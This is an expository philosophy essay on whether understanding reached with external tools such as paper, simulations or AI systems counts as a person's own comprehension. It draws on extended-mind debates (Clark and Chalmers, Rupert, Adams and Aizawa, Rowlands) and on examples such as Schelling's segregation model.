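# Whether understanding held in external tools counts as human comprehension

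## The question and the terms it turns on

Most people can work out 567 × 843 with pen and paper, but few can do it in their heads. It would be odd to conclude that someone who needs the paper can't do arithmetic. In *Where is the understanding?*, the philosopher Toon asks why anyone should hold understanding to a stricter standard. People grasp many things only while using a tool, such as a sheet of paper, a computer program or an AI system. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether such a person understands the matter, whether the person and the tool understand it jointly, or whether in some cases nobody understands it, even though the answer is right.

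The multiplication example goes back to *Schemata and Sequential Thought* (Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and colleagues, 1986), which modelled the mind as a network of simple units that settles on an interpretation of a pattern all at once. Such a network recognises things well but handles long chains of logical steps badly, so Rumelhart and colleagues had to explain how people manage them. They used 343 × 822. Nobody sees the answer at a glance, but a schoolchild who writes 822 under 343 can see that a 6 belongs at the foot of the right-hand column, and once the 6 is written down, the next step is just as easy to see. Besides storing the digits, the page breaks one problem that the brain handles badly into small ones that it handles well. They added that people who do such sums in their heads do so mainly by imagining the paper. If that is right, even arithmetic done without paper develops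 from skill in using it.

We can easily test whether a person can multiply 567 by 843 on paper by checking that they get 477,981. It is harder to test whether they understand multiplication, because people can get the same answer with very different levels of understanding. One pupil shifts the second row one place to the left because the 4 in 843 stands for forty, while another does it because the teacher said to. Both get full marks, and the difference shows only when the question changes. If 843 became 844, the first pupil could add another 567 to get 478,548, while the second would have to start again. A third pupil types the problem into a calculator and may not know what multiplication is.

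A pupil who knows why the row shifts in long multiplication still can't work out the product without paper. She has the reason in her head but does much of the work on the page, and a score of one out of one doesn't show this.

### Knowing, predicting and understanding

Here, "understanding" and "comprehension" both mean grasping how the parts of a subject depend on each other, which shows in what a person can do with that grasp. Knowledge can require much less. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out, a person can know that it is raining by opening their eyes, with no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding even a spilled cup of coffee requires connecting the spill with something else, such as the knee that jolted the table.

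The philosopher Stephen Grimm similarly contrasts knowing that an eclipse occurred with understanding why, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. Predicting an eclipse is different from both, since someone with a long enough list of dates could notice that eclipses recur at regular intervals and forecast the next one without knowing that the Moon comes between the Earth and the Sun.

Toon works through the gap between knowledge and understanding with two people watching a Boeing 747 take off. Tom asks why planes fly. Barbara is an aeronautical engineer and understands why. The answer she would give starts from Bernoulli's principle, which links faster-moving air to lower pressure: air moves at different speeds above and below the wing, the pressures differ, and the difference pushes the wing up. (A full account of lift needs more than this, but nothing in the example hangs on the rest.)

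Tom may already know the principle and still fail to understand, in at least two ways. He may not have realized that the principle is relevant to planes. Or he may see that it is relevant but be unable to apply it, because he doesn't know how to find the speed of the air around the wing. Students who can recite a law of physics but can't use it to solve a problem are in the same position.

Suppose Barbara now tells Tom the whole story. He trusts her, with good reason, and believes every sentence. He knows that the difference in pressure lifts the wing, but he may still not see how it does. *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?* (Grimm 2006) describes the same predicament. The gauges in Grimm's 1991 Volkswagen have stopped working, and a mechanic tells him that a bad ignition switch is the cause. He now has an excellent basis for believing this, but no grasp of how a switch could cause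 the fault. More testimony need not help, because you can "pile up assents as high as you like without getting a grasping", as Grimm puts it. A pupil, for example, can accept each line of a proof on the teacher's word and still not see why the theorem holds.

What-if questions, which are about how the outcome would differ if something were changed, show what Tom lacks. Toon asks what would happen if the wings were flat instead of curved, or if the plane were in a vacuum. Barbara can work out an answer to either question, but Tom has to go back and ask her.

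Predicting an event is also different from understanding it. With a table of take-off speeds for every loaded weight, Tom can forecast when a 747 will leave the runway about as well as Barbara can. The table does not cover flat wings, so he cannot say what would happen if the plane had them. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since an answer to a what-if question is itself a prediction, but Barbara's grasp lets her answer questions about cases that nobody has tabulated. A program that answered what-if questions for Tom would make the distinction harder to see, because he would give the same answers as Barbara while possibly grasping no more than before.

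People can also mistake the feeling of understanding, such as the "aha" moment when something falls into place, for understanding itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Henk de Regt's argument that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and notes that conspiracy theories give some audiences a rich sense of having understood. So Tom's assurance that he now sees it can't settle the question either.

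### Terms for thinking with tools

Several research traditions describe what goes on between a person and a tool, and their names are easy to mix up.

Extended cognition is the view that a tool outside the body can be part of a person's thinking. The best-known test comes from Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind*, which counts a part of the world as part of the thinking if it does a job we would readily call thinking had it happened inside the head. On this view, the columns of figures on the page are part of the pupil's calculation, just as her memory of the times tables is. The extended mind is a stronger claim, that lasting mental states such as beliefs can consist partly of things outside the body, such as the notebook in which their character Otto keeps what he can't remember.

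According to the rival view, embedded cognition, thinking depends heavily on tools and surroundings, often in ways nobody expected, but takes place only inside the person. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, compares the two views as competing explanations of the same behaviour. Both sides agree that the pupil needs the paper, but they disagree about whether it is part of her thinking or something she uses to think.

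Distributed cognition is the study of thinking as the work of a whole group of people and instruments. In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) treat a ship's bridge or an airliner's cockpit as a single system that includes everything working together on the task. They then ask how the group's abilities differ from those of the people in it, since a crew may be able to do something that no member can.

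Cognitive offloading is the use of an action or a tool to reduce the mental work a task requires. Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) gives everyday examples, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The term describes behaviour without specifying where the mind ends, so defenders of extended cognition and of embedded cognition can both use it.

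None of these terms refers to understanding. A person could accept that the paper is part of the pupil's thinking and still deny that the pupil understands what she is doing, because a lot of thinking involves little understanding.

### Four possible verdicts

Tom now has a laptop with a program that models airflow over a wing. Somebody asks him what would happen to the lift if the wing were flat, and he uses the program to give the right answer. One might conclude four different things about him.

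- Tom understands. He chose what to change in the model, he can say why the result came out as it did, and he could take the next question in his stride. The program serves him as paper serves the pupil who knows why the row shifts.
- Only Tom and the program together understand. Neither would get far alone: he can't trace the effects of the wing's shape, and the program can't tell which effects bear on the question. Between them they follow how lift depends on shape, and when he shuts the laptop nothing that follows it is left.
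- Tom understands only the part that he holds in his head. He grasps that higher pressure below the wing pushes it up. How the shape of the wing produces that pressure is the program's business, and there he is taking its word, much as he took Barbara's.
- Nobody understands. The program matched the question to a stored sentence, and Tom read the sentence out. The answer is right, and no grasp of anything lies behind it.

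The understander is whoever or whatever gets the credit for the understanding: a person, a person with a tool, or a group. Some people who work on the mind prefer to credit the person and the tool together. In *The extended mind and why it matters for cognitive science research*, Trott thinks it misleading, or at least imprecise, to call his computer a part of his mind. He would say that he and the computer form one thinking system at a particular time and place, and that this system disappears, at least for a while, when he walks away. His point concerns thinking in general. Applied to understanding, it would mean that a person has a share in the understanding while using the computer and loses that share on leaving it.

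A correct answer, or even a long run of correct answers to questions of one kind, fits all four verdicts equally well. The theories discussed in the last few pages don't settle which verdict is right either. Someone who accepts extended cognition could say that Tom understands, with the program as a part of him, or that the pair understands. Someone who prefers embedded cognition could say that Tom understands with the program's help, or that he understands only the part in his head, depending on how much of the work he can follow.

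The tool might also understand by itself. Nobody raises this possibility about paper, but some people do about AI systems. If an AI system did understand, "nobody understands" would have to become "no person understands". Tom still wouldn't understand why planes fly. The person beside him already did, and her understanding did not become his when she told him about it.

The answer matters in practice when people claim to comprehend AI systems. Researchers study large AI systems through other software because nobody traces their workings by hand. This software includes programs that search for patterns among a system's internal numbers and other AI systems that describe those patterns in words. Suppose a researcher uses these tools and says she understands the system. If she does, she should be able to notice when the software's explanation is wrong and say what the system would do in untested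 conditions. If only she and the software together understand it, her comprehension fails whenever the software fails, and she may have no independent way to detect the failure. If she understands only the part in her head, somebody should find out which part that is before relying on her for the rest. If nobody understands it, she has a record of correct predictions, which is useful but gives her little reason for confidence once conditions change. A company or regulator that hears "we understand this system" needs to know which of these the speaker means.

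Deciding whether understanding held in external tools counts as human comprehension takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to define what understanding the matter at hand would consist of, because otherwise there is nothing to look for. The second is to ask whether the tool is part of the person's mind, and the third is to ask whether understanding, as opposed to memory or calculation, can lie partly outside the head. It makes sense to separate what the person understands from what the whole system understands only after these steps. The evidence for that separation comes from testing the person with the tool, the person without it, and the tool alone on the same questions. People's own reports come after the tests, since people can believe they understand more than their answers show. Machine-produced mathematical proofs are a good first case because everyone can agree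 that a proof is correct and still disagree about whether anybody understands it. The claim that people can still comprehend advanced AI systems is the harder case and comes last.

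## Fix what understanding would consist in

People could reach four different verdicts on Tom and his airflow program without disagreeing about anything that happened, partly because they mean different things by "understanding". Some philosophers take it to be a mental state of grasping connections, some an ability, and some correct what-if inference. Barbara understands by any of these accounts, but they give different verdicts on people who succeed only with a tool.

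### Grasping how things fit together

The philosopher Wayne Riggs, whom Toon quotes, says that a person who understands a subject "sees the way things fit together". Tom believed every sentence of Barbara's story but did not see how it fit together. Catherine Elgin requires the same of anyone who wants to understand the Comanches' dominance of the southern plains of North America. Jonathan Kvanvig, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly describes the connections as explanatory and conceptual ones between pieces of information.

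"Seeing" and "grasping" are metaphors that give an examiner little to look for. Grimm makes them more definite by borrowing a test from James Woodward, the ability to answer what-if questions. By that test, Grimm doesn't understand why the gauges in his car are dead. A referee objected that he does at least understand that they would have worked with a good ignition switch. Grimm is sympathetic to the objection, and he seems to have little reason to resist it, since one correct what-if answer looks like a very small amount of understanding.

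Grimm still treats grasping as something that happens in the mind. He compares two ways a child can accept that 2 + 2 = 4. She can take it from a reliable teacher, or she can see that it couldn't be otherwise. In the second case, her acceptance includes a grasp of why the claim is true. He proposes that understanding is belief of this second kind.

If that is right, a correct answer that came through a tool is only evidence about the person's mind, and sometimes weak evidence. When Tom reads the program's answer off the screen, he accepts a true sentence, much as he did when Barbara explained lift. The pupil who knows why the second row shifts does better, because she sees the reason for each step herself. A harder case is someone who can follow every line of a long argument on the page but can never hold all of it in mind at once. The metaphor of seeing doesn't settle whether she has grasped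 the argument or only its parts.

Grimm adds a condition on where the information came from. Suppose a negligent writer makes up a book of claims about the Comanches, and by luck all of them are true. A clever reader pieces them together into a correct explanation of why the Comanches dominated the plains. Grimm credits the reader with some kind of achievement but not with understanding why they did. Kvanvig is more lenient, and allows that a reader may understand even if his dyslexia happens to turn the falsehoods in a history book into truths, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. So a program that was right by luck could give its user understanding on Kvanvig's view, but not on Grimm's, however well the user grasped the connections in its output.

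### An ability to use what one knows

Other philosophers emphasize what someone who understands can do. Elgin is also among them, along with Henk de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld, so the two accounts overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates their view with car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen before and predict how a change in one part will affect the others.

Alison Hills calls the ability that understanding requires "cognitive control". Suppose someone believes, on good authority, that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy. He may be able to repeat this reason with only a dim sense of how it supports the conclusion. For Hills, he understands only if he can work with that connection and draw inferences from it. Philosophers who take this view usually expect him to be able to explain why giving is right, judge whether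 the same reason applies to a new case, such as a donation to an opera house, and work out what would have to change for the conclusion to be different.

Some philosophers doubt that the abilities involved in understanding are special. Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge also requires abilities, since I know that the traffic light is red only if I would have noticed had it been green. Kareem Khalifa likewise regards the abilities in understanding as "especially unspecial". These doubts don't refute the ability account, but they do show that it has to name the right abilities, since Tom also has abilities, such as typing a question and reading a reply.

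*Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens, 2024) suggests one candidate: a person grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise instances of it. By this standard, a user who could tell a high-pressure region from a low-pressure one only by the label on the screen would have a poor grasp of pressure, even if the labels were always right.

In *Understanding as representation manipulability*, Wilkenfeld (2013) argues for a stricter account, on which understanding something means having a representation of it that one could mentally manipulate in useful ways. Tom can flatten the wing on his screen at will, but this alone doesn't give him understanding. He would also need a mental representation that he could alter and draw conclusions from. He may well have a crude one, enough to decide which feature of the wing to change, in which case he understands a little.

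Toon distinguishes two ways of reading the ability account. On the first, understanding is nothing more than doing the relevant things successfully, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is inside or outside the head. On the second, understanding is whatever mental state or process underlies the performance. The tool can then be part of the setting in which a person uses her own ability, as a violin is for a violinist. Toon thinks the second reading has a drawback, because an engineer who works with diagrams and one who works with formulas would have different mental states, and "understanding" would no longer name one thing. This drawback seems minor, since we say that two people both know the way home even if one follows landmarks and the other counts streets.

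A violinist needs an instrument but can still play, whereas someone who can't play at all can produce the same music by putting on a recording. On the ability account, whether Tom understands depends on which of the two he more closely resembles, and that depends on how much he does with the program.

### Correct what-if inference

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, define understanding a phenomenon as being able to make correct what-if inferences about it, rather than as having a special mental state. These inferences may concern what would have happened if the past had gone differently, what would happen if someone made a change, or how someone could get a result she wants. Someone who answers every such question fluently but wrongly has no understanding of the phenomenon.

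Understanding therefore comes in degrees. A person understands the aspects of a matter about which she can make correct inferences, and the number and precision of those inferences determine how much she understands. An engineer who can say that a change to the wing would reduce lift understands something, but she understands more if she can also say by roughly how much, and what the same change would do at another speed. Counting correct inferences isn't enough, since anyone could generate a thousand questions by varying the length of the wing a millimetre at a time. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski partly allow for this by saying that some increases in understanding are worth more than others, and that the inferences to care about are those that matter for theory or practice.

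They also argue that we already judge understanding this way. We tell whether a student has understood by what she can infer, not by looking into her mind. She may need a good mental model to infer well, but we judge the model by her inferences. Like de Regt, they distinguish the feeling of having understood from understanding itself.

This leads Kuorikoski and Ylikoski to their most unusual claim, that when a scientist draws inferences with the help of equations on paper, a computer or a physical model, the understander is the scientist and the model together. Their reason is that neither can make those inferences alone. They admit that this may sound unintuitive, but they think that's because people confuse understanding with the feeling of understanding, which is confined to the scientist's mind.

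That explains some of the resistance but probably not all of it. On this account, the pupil and her paper understand the multiplication, and Tom and his program understand how lift depends on the wing. Both cases get the same verdict, although the pupil knows why she does what she does and Tom may not. Someone who finds it odd to say that a person and a tool understand something together may be objecting that the account ignores this difference, and may have no particular interest in feelings.

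### Schelling's checkerboard

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's main example is a model that the economist Thomas Schelling devised to study why cities are so often ethnically segregated. A real city is too large and complicated to reason about directly, so Schelling replaced it with a checkerboard. Two kinds of agents, A's and B's, occupy most of the squares. Each agent stands for a person or a family and has a preference about its neighbours. A dissatisfied agent moves to an empty square, chosen at random in the version Kuorikoski and Ylikoski describe. Agents keep moving until everyone is satisfied.

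A reader can easily work out one result without a board. If every agent wants its own kind to be in the majority around it, which is close to wanting segregation, the agents will keep moving until the two groups have separated. Each time an A moves, for example, its old neighbourhood becomes less attractive to the A's who stay, and its new one becomes less attractive to the B's who live there.

The outcome is much harder to foresee when nobody wants segregation. Suppose the agents only dislike being in a small minority, and move if fewer than a third of their neighbours are of their own kind. An agent's neighbours are those on the squares touching its own, so an agent in the middle of a full board has eight. If A's and B's alternate across the whole board, everyone is content, because an agent in the middle has four neighbours of its own kind out of eight, and even an agent in a corner has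 one out of three. A thoroughly mixed city could therefore suit everybody, and one might expect the agents to settle into something like it.

Now take a less tidy board, where one A has three A's and five B's around it. It is outnumbered but stays, since three out of eight is more than a third. Then one of the three A's moves away, leaving an empty square. Now only two of the first A's seven neighbours are A's, which is less than a third, so it leaves too. The two A's it leaves behind have each lost an A neighbour, and one of them may now move. Wherever the first A lands, it makes the B's around it slightly more outnumbered.

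Anyone can follow these few moves with a pencil, and they make a chain reaction believable. They don't show whether it stops after a dozen moves or spreads across the board. Every agent's choice depends on the choices of others, and human working memory can't keep track of so many changes at once. According to Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, working out when such a cascade will occur is completely beyond unaided reasoning. One would have to know which preferences are enough to set it off, how neighbourhood size affects it, and which neighbourhood arrangements are vulnerable.

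Sociologists and economists have used formal versions of the model to show that the cascade does continue until the board is highly segregated, even when the agents only want to avoid being less than a third of their neighbourhood. This result holds under most changes to the size of the neighbourhood, the agents' preferences or the number of vacancies. Some other changes can produce a mixed city, such as changes to the structure of neighbourhoods, the chance of random errors or the mathematical form of the preferences. Someone who knows these results and can work with the model can answer what-if questions that nobody could answer by thinking alone.

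The gain is mostly in number and less in precision. A computer calculates every move exactly, but the board leaves out most of what makes one city differ from another. The simulation can therefore support the claim that some factor affects how fast or how often segregation arises, but a planner in Chicago can't learn from it how much that factor matters there.

### Understanding a model and understanding with it

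Kuorikoski and Ylikoski distinguish understanding a model from understanding the world with the model, because a person can know a great deal about the checkerboard model but very little about cities.

Understanding a model means knowing how its results change when its assumptions change. Getting a result from it is only part of this. A person who understands the checkerboard model can also adapt it to a new situation, predict which new parts will fit with the old ones, and judge which parts matter most when she applies it to a real place.

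A student who downloads a ready-made simulation may have almost none of this. She can move a slider from a third to a half and report what happens. But if there is no slider for making agents move to the nearest vacancy instead of a random one, she can't say what that change would do. She also can't say which cities the simulation suits. According to Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, this sort of user has a very limited understanding of the underlying mechanisms. A convenient package lets people run a simulation without thinking about its assumptions, which they couldn't avoid if they programmed it from scratch. But a good interface also helps people draw more inferences and make fewer mistakes, which on this account adds to understanding.

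The opposite failure is to understand the model but misunderstand the city. Schelling's model leaves out several well-known causes of segregation, such as differences in wealth between groups, housing discrimination, and the location of jobs. An urban sociologist skilled with the simulation may begin to see Schelling's process behind every divided city. To explain segregation in Detroit, she would have to know whether families there moved for the reasons the model assumes, and she can't learn that by running the simulation again. So Kuorikoski and Ylikoski call understanding the model necessary but not sufficient for understanding something with it.

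A more lifelike model wouldn't necessarily help her. If she added every known detail of Detroit, she might reproduce its map accurately but no longer be able to say what depends on what, because the model would be too complicated for her to handle. The same model can therefore give one user much more understanding than another.

### Reading the answers off a machine

One objection to ability accounts is that they are too generous. Imagine a city planner with a machine that stores the correct answers to a million questions about the checkerboard. She types in a question and reads out the reply, perhaps without knowing what the A's and B's stand for. Her answers are correct, numerous and precise, so she and the machine seem to do very well by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's measure.

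Toon considers a related case, in which Tom sits at his computer with the web address of an online aeronautics course. Tom can get all the information and might work through it given enough time, but nobody would say he already understands aeronautics. Part of Toon's explanation is that Tom would be slow and hesitant, and we are reluctant to credit understanding to people who take very long to answer. This explanation doesn't apply to the planner, whose machine replies at once.

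A better reply is that reading out answers is only a small part of the ability. Toon notes that someone who follows a procedure by rote can't cope when circumstances change, whereas Barbara could work out what swept-back wings would do, even if she needed pen and paper. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also list adapting a model to new situations. If the planner is asked about a city where families can move only to homes they can afford, the machine has no stored answer. Somebody has to decide how to represent rent on a checkerboard, change the rules and run the model again. An expert on Schelling's model could do this and the planner couldn't, so they differ in ability even though their stored answers are exactly the same.

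The reply works only if there are some questions the machine can't answer, so that the person has to take over. Suppose the planner gets a better machine, an AI system that also adapts the model. She describes the city in ordinary words. The system adds rents to the board, rewrites the rules, checks whether the result holds under other reasonable assumptions, and lists the cities it doesn't apply to. The planner reads all this out. Together, she and the system can now adapt the model to new cases, even though she has learned nothing.

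One could also require her, for instance, to notice when the system has adapted the model badly, but a second program could check for that. A machine might come to have any ability one adds to the list, so a longer list can't by itself show that the person understands.

The planner is a difficult case for Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's own position. They hold that understanding consists in correct what-if inference, and also that nobody understands the world with a model without understanding the model. The planner doesn't understand the model, yet the planner and the system together keep producing correct inferences about cities. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could reply that the pair understands the model, since the system is half of the pair and does the adapting. This is consistent, but the distinction between using a model and understanding it would then apply to the pair and not to the planner.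 They might not mind, because they think science aims to increase our collective ability to make correct inferences, and that it matters little how much of the work happens in a scientist's brain. But it matters a great deal to somebody who wants to know whether the planner comprehends segregation.

Grimm, Hills and Wilkenfeld can say plainly that she doesn't understand, because she has taken the system's word, doesn't control the connection between preferences and outcomes, and has nothing in mind that she could usefully manipulate. The expert is harder for them to account for, since she can't follow a cascade across the board in her head either. If understanding required that, nobody would understand how mild preferences can divide a city. So the person must do some of the reasoning herself, but not all of it.

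Whether someone understands segregation depends on which steps she is able to take herself, not on which ones she happens to take. If the expert borrowed the planner's AI system, she too might only type and read, but she would still understand segregation. She differs from the planner because she could go back to a plain simulation, which only runs the rules it is given, and adapt it herself. The reply about adapting therefore holds if one specifies in advance which steps a tool may take over and which the person must be able to take. For segregation, a sensible choice is to let the machine run the board and require the person to be able to choose the rules, change them for a new case, and judge whether they fit the city. Someone could draw the line a little differently, much as teachers disagree about which exams should allow calculators, but without some such line, the planner's perfect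 answers don't settle whether she understands anything.

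## Decide whether the tool is part of the person's mind

We can separate the steps a tool may take over from the steps a person must be able to take only if we can tell the tool from the person. If the tool is part of the person's mind, then she does whatever it does. The city planner could object that she does adapt Schelling's checkerboard to new cities, using a part of her mind that runs on somebody else's computer. To answer her, we need to know what makes something outside the head part of a mind.

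Most of the debate starts from Clark and Chalmers, who argue first for extended cognition and then for the stronger claim about beliefs.

### Tetris and the parity principle

In the computer game Tetris, the player has to fit falling shapes into gaps. Clark and Chalmers imagine three people judging whether a shape will fit. One turns the shape in her imagination. Another can do that or press a button that turns it on the screen. The third, in a science-fiction future, has a brain implant that turns it as fast as the button would. Almost everyone would agree that using the implant is part of the third person's thinking. But the button does the same job, so why should it count for less? It is outside the skull, but the dispute is about whether that matters.

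Real players already use the button this way. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. They found that players often press the button to see whether a shape fits, not just to position one they have already judged.

Clark and Chalmers generalise from such cases in their parity principle, the test for extended cognition mentioned earlier. A part of the world counts as part of the thinking if it works as a process that, done in the head, we would have "no hesitation in recognizing as part of the ...". The pupil's written columns pass this test because we would count them as part of her calculation if she pictured them instead.

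The person and the tool also have to influence each other. The pupil writes a digit, and the digit changes what she does next. Without the paper she does worse, much as she would if she lost the use of part of her brain.

Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that a mind includes only what a person can take anywhere, which would exclude paper. They agree that this portable core is worth studying, but point out that it is hard to keep tools out of it. People count on their fingers, and engineers used to wear slide rules on their belts. In their view, the objection shows only that the connection between person and tool must be reliable. It needn't be perfect, since sleep and drink interrupt the brain's own abilities too.

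### Otto and Inga

Someone could accept all of this and still hold that beliefs are in the head. The philosopher Gertler says that a calculator a person always keeps clipped to her and consistently uses may be part of her cognitive processing, but that it is more contentious to claim that particular beliefs lie outside her brain.

Clark and Chalmers argue for the more contentious claim with a story about two New Yorkers. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down whatever he learns, and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook, and goes there too.

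Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Most beliefs are like this, stored until they are needed. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto had the same belief before he opened his notebook, because the entry did for him what a stored memory did for her. They add a twin who is exactly like Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he walks to 51st Street. The two men believe different things about the museum, and the only present difference between them is in their notebooks.

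Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative view that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is when he looks. They argue that this view adds a needless step to every explanation of what he does. Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed her memory held the address and then consulted it.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because the extra step is sometimes useful. If Otto leaves his notebook on a bus and then can't find the museum, his friends will mention the notebook to explain why. Clark and Chalmers could answer that we also mention Inga's memory when it fails her. So simplicity probably doesn't favour either description by much, and the case depends on whether Otto and Inga differ in a way that matters.

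Otto and Inga differ in several ways that Clark and Chalmers think are superficial. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but Inga also loses access to her memory when she is asleep. Someone could steal the notebook, just as a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. Otto retrieves his information slowly, but so might Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and we would still say that Lucy knows where the museum is. Otto also has to see the entry, but the robot in the *Terminator* films sees its memories displayed in front of it, and they still seem like memories.

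### The glue and trust conditions

A person doesn't believe everything she can look up, so Clark and Chalmers list the features of Otto's case that make it convincing. His notebook is reliably at hand, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant. He can easily get information from it, and he automatically believes what he finds. These are the glue and trust conditions, which Toon later applies to understanding.

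Otto also consciously endorsed each piece of information in his notebook at some time in the past, and it is there because he endorsed it. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether a belief requires past endorsement. People may acquire ordinary beliefs without noticing, for example through subliminal perception, and it would be odd to require past endorsement only for information in a notebook.

Tools can meet the conditions to different degrees. A pocket organiser resembles Otto's notebook if its owner rarely acts without it, but its contents are less clearly among her beliefs if she often says "I don't know" when the answer is in it. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet was likely to fail on several counts, unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. They thought certain files on a person's own computer might qualify. They also saw no reason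 in principle why another person couldn't serve the same role as the notebook, such as a spouse who remembers all the names.

### The telephone directory

An obvious objection is that these conditions count far too much as part of the mind. Rupert's *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* uses the example of directory assistance, which people called to ask for a telephone number. Otto can easily call the operator at any time, and he believes whatever number he hears. The glue and trust conditions therefore imply that he already has a true belief about every listed stranger's telephone number. That is absurd, and with a search engine he would count as already believing far more.

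Requiring past endorsement rules out the strangers' numbers, since Otto has never thought about them. But Rupert thinks the requirement creates a different problem, because conscious endorsement happens inside the person. If an entry becomes a belief only because of something in Otto's head, then the boundary between him and his surroundings matters after all, and it seems more natural to say that he has a mind and uses a notebook. Defenders of the extended mind must either accept the absurd beliefs or give the inner person a special status.

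Defenders of extended cognition can accept that inner acts have a special status. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes a passage from Clark's 2008 book that describes human thinking as "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". Rupert replies that this leaves little reason to prefer extended to embedded cognition. But something outside the head can be part of the mind even if only an inner act could have given it that role, just as a sheet of paper is part of a contract even though only a signature could make it a contract. Rupert's dilemma shows that past endorsement makes the theory less radical, but not that the theory is false.

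A weaker requirement would be that the person must have caused the record to exist. Rupert rejects this because someone can create an enormous database with one keystroke and never have grasped its contents. This example was fairly unusual in 2004, but anyone who asks a chatbot for a long report now does much the same thing.

### Being connected to a mind and being part of one

In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), Adams and Aizawa defend what they take to be common sense, that people think with their brains and that tools help. They compare this to a person cutting thick branches with lopping shears. We can call the person and the shears a single system, but it doesn't follow that the processes in her muscles spread into the blades. They accuse defenders of extended cognition of inferring that an object is part of the thinking from the fact that it is connected to the thinker. Rowlands, in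 *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive* (2009), quotes them as calling this "the most common mistake that extended mind theorists make".

Adams and Aizawa accept that thinking could happen outside the skull, and they even accept the parity principle. They point out that some spiders inject their prey with enzymes and digest it before swallowing, so digestion can take place outside the body. Thinking could have turned out the same way, but they believe that in fact it hasn't. Finding out where thinking happens requires a mark of the cognitive, a feature that separates thinking from everything else. They propose two necessary conditions.

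One objection to counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind concerns meaning. The words in the notebook mean what they do because English speakers use them that way. Inga's memory of the address doesn't depend on any convention for its meaning. Adams and Aizawa call this second kind of meaning non-derived content, and hold that all thinking involves it. Otto's entries lack it, so on this view they aren't beliefs. The case for the Tetris shapes on the screen is even weaker, because they are the shapes the player has to fit together, not representations of them.

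The other condition concerns how the process works. Sciences group things by their underlying causes, and Adams and Aizawa expect a science of thinking to do the same. A chess program and a grandmaster may both play well, but the program examines millions of positions and the grandmaster very few, so Adams and Aizawa think the two processes are of different cognitive kinds. Likewise, Otto has to pick up his notebook, turn the pages and read, none of which Inga does.

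Rupert makes a similar point about memory. To follow a long conversation, people keep a running record in their heads of who said what, and they do this without effort. Someone who kept the record in a notebook and leafed back through it would ruin the conversation. A theory of conversation therefore has to treat the two kinds of storage differently. Wheeler's *In Search of Clarity about Parity* (2011) lists other differences that critics have drawn from psychology. For instance, people recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, but a notebook's owner can find the middle entries as easily as the rest.

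These differences may not disqualify a tool. If a patient recalled the middle of every list as well as the ends, psychologists would be surprised, but they wouldn't conclude that she had no memory. Wheeler argues that the human brain shouldn't set the standard. The parity principle requires equal treatment, so to apply it we need a scientific account of thinking that doesn't mention location. Some differences would count against a tool on any such account, because a device that couldn't store information and retrieve it when relevant wouldn't be a memory even inside the head. So Wheeler agrees with Adams and Aizawa that defenders of extended cognition need a mark of the cognitive, but disagrees about what it is.

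Clark prefers to do without a theory of what counts as thinking. Wheeler reports that Clark suspects the mechanisms behind thinking are too varied for any single theory to cover. Clark would rely instead on our rough, everyday sense of what is part of thinking and what is part of, say, digestion, once we ignore where it happens. Wheeler doubts that this sense is enough, because people already assume that the mind is inside the head. Wheeler seems right, since many people's first reaction to Otto is that he doesn't know where the museum is until he looks it up.

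Rowlands answers the critics more directly. He says one can argue that something once thought only to accompany thinking is really part of it without confusing the two. He also thinks extended cognition needs the differences between notebooks and memories, since a tool that did only what the brain already does would add nothing. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes a passage in which the philosopher Robert Wilson and Clark likewise say that the inner and outer contributions are usually very different in nature, "yet deeply integrated and complementary".

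Rowlands also supplies a mark of the cognitive. He counts a process as cognitive if it meets four conditions:

- It transforms things that carry information.
- Its proper function is to make available information that would otherwise be unavailable.
- It does this by producing a representation in the person, such as a perception or a belief.
- It belongs to that person.

His example is a Peruvian official who records information in knotted cords. The official has to remember only the code. When he reads the knots the next day, he regains information he would otherwise have forgotten. The knots have their meaning by convention, but the perceptions and beliefs they produce in him don't. So if the process includes the person as well as the cord, it satisfies even the demand for non-derived content. Adams and Aizawa leave some room for this answer, since they admit they don't know how far every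 part of a cognitive process must have such content.

The answer works better for thinking than for belief. The official's reading is a process that happens partly inside the head. No such process is going on while Otto's notebook is in his pocket, and Rowlands's argument doesn't show that the ink on its pages is a belief.

Rowlands's last condition is that the process must belong to somebody. He includes it to avoid saying that thinking goes on inside a calculator or a telescope in use, both of which meet his first three conditions. The mirrors in a telescope, for example, transform information and help to produce a perception of Saturn's rings. Rowlands admits that explaining what it means for a process to belong to somebody is among the hardest tasks in understanding thought, but he adds that it is just as hard for people who confine thinking to the brain. Adams and Aizawa have a similar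 difficulty with their own second condition, since by their account cognitive science still knows relatively little about how thinking works.

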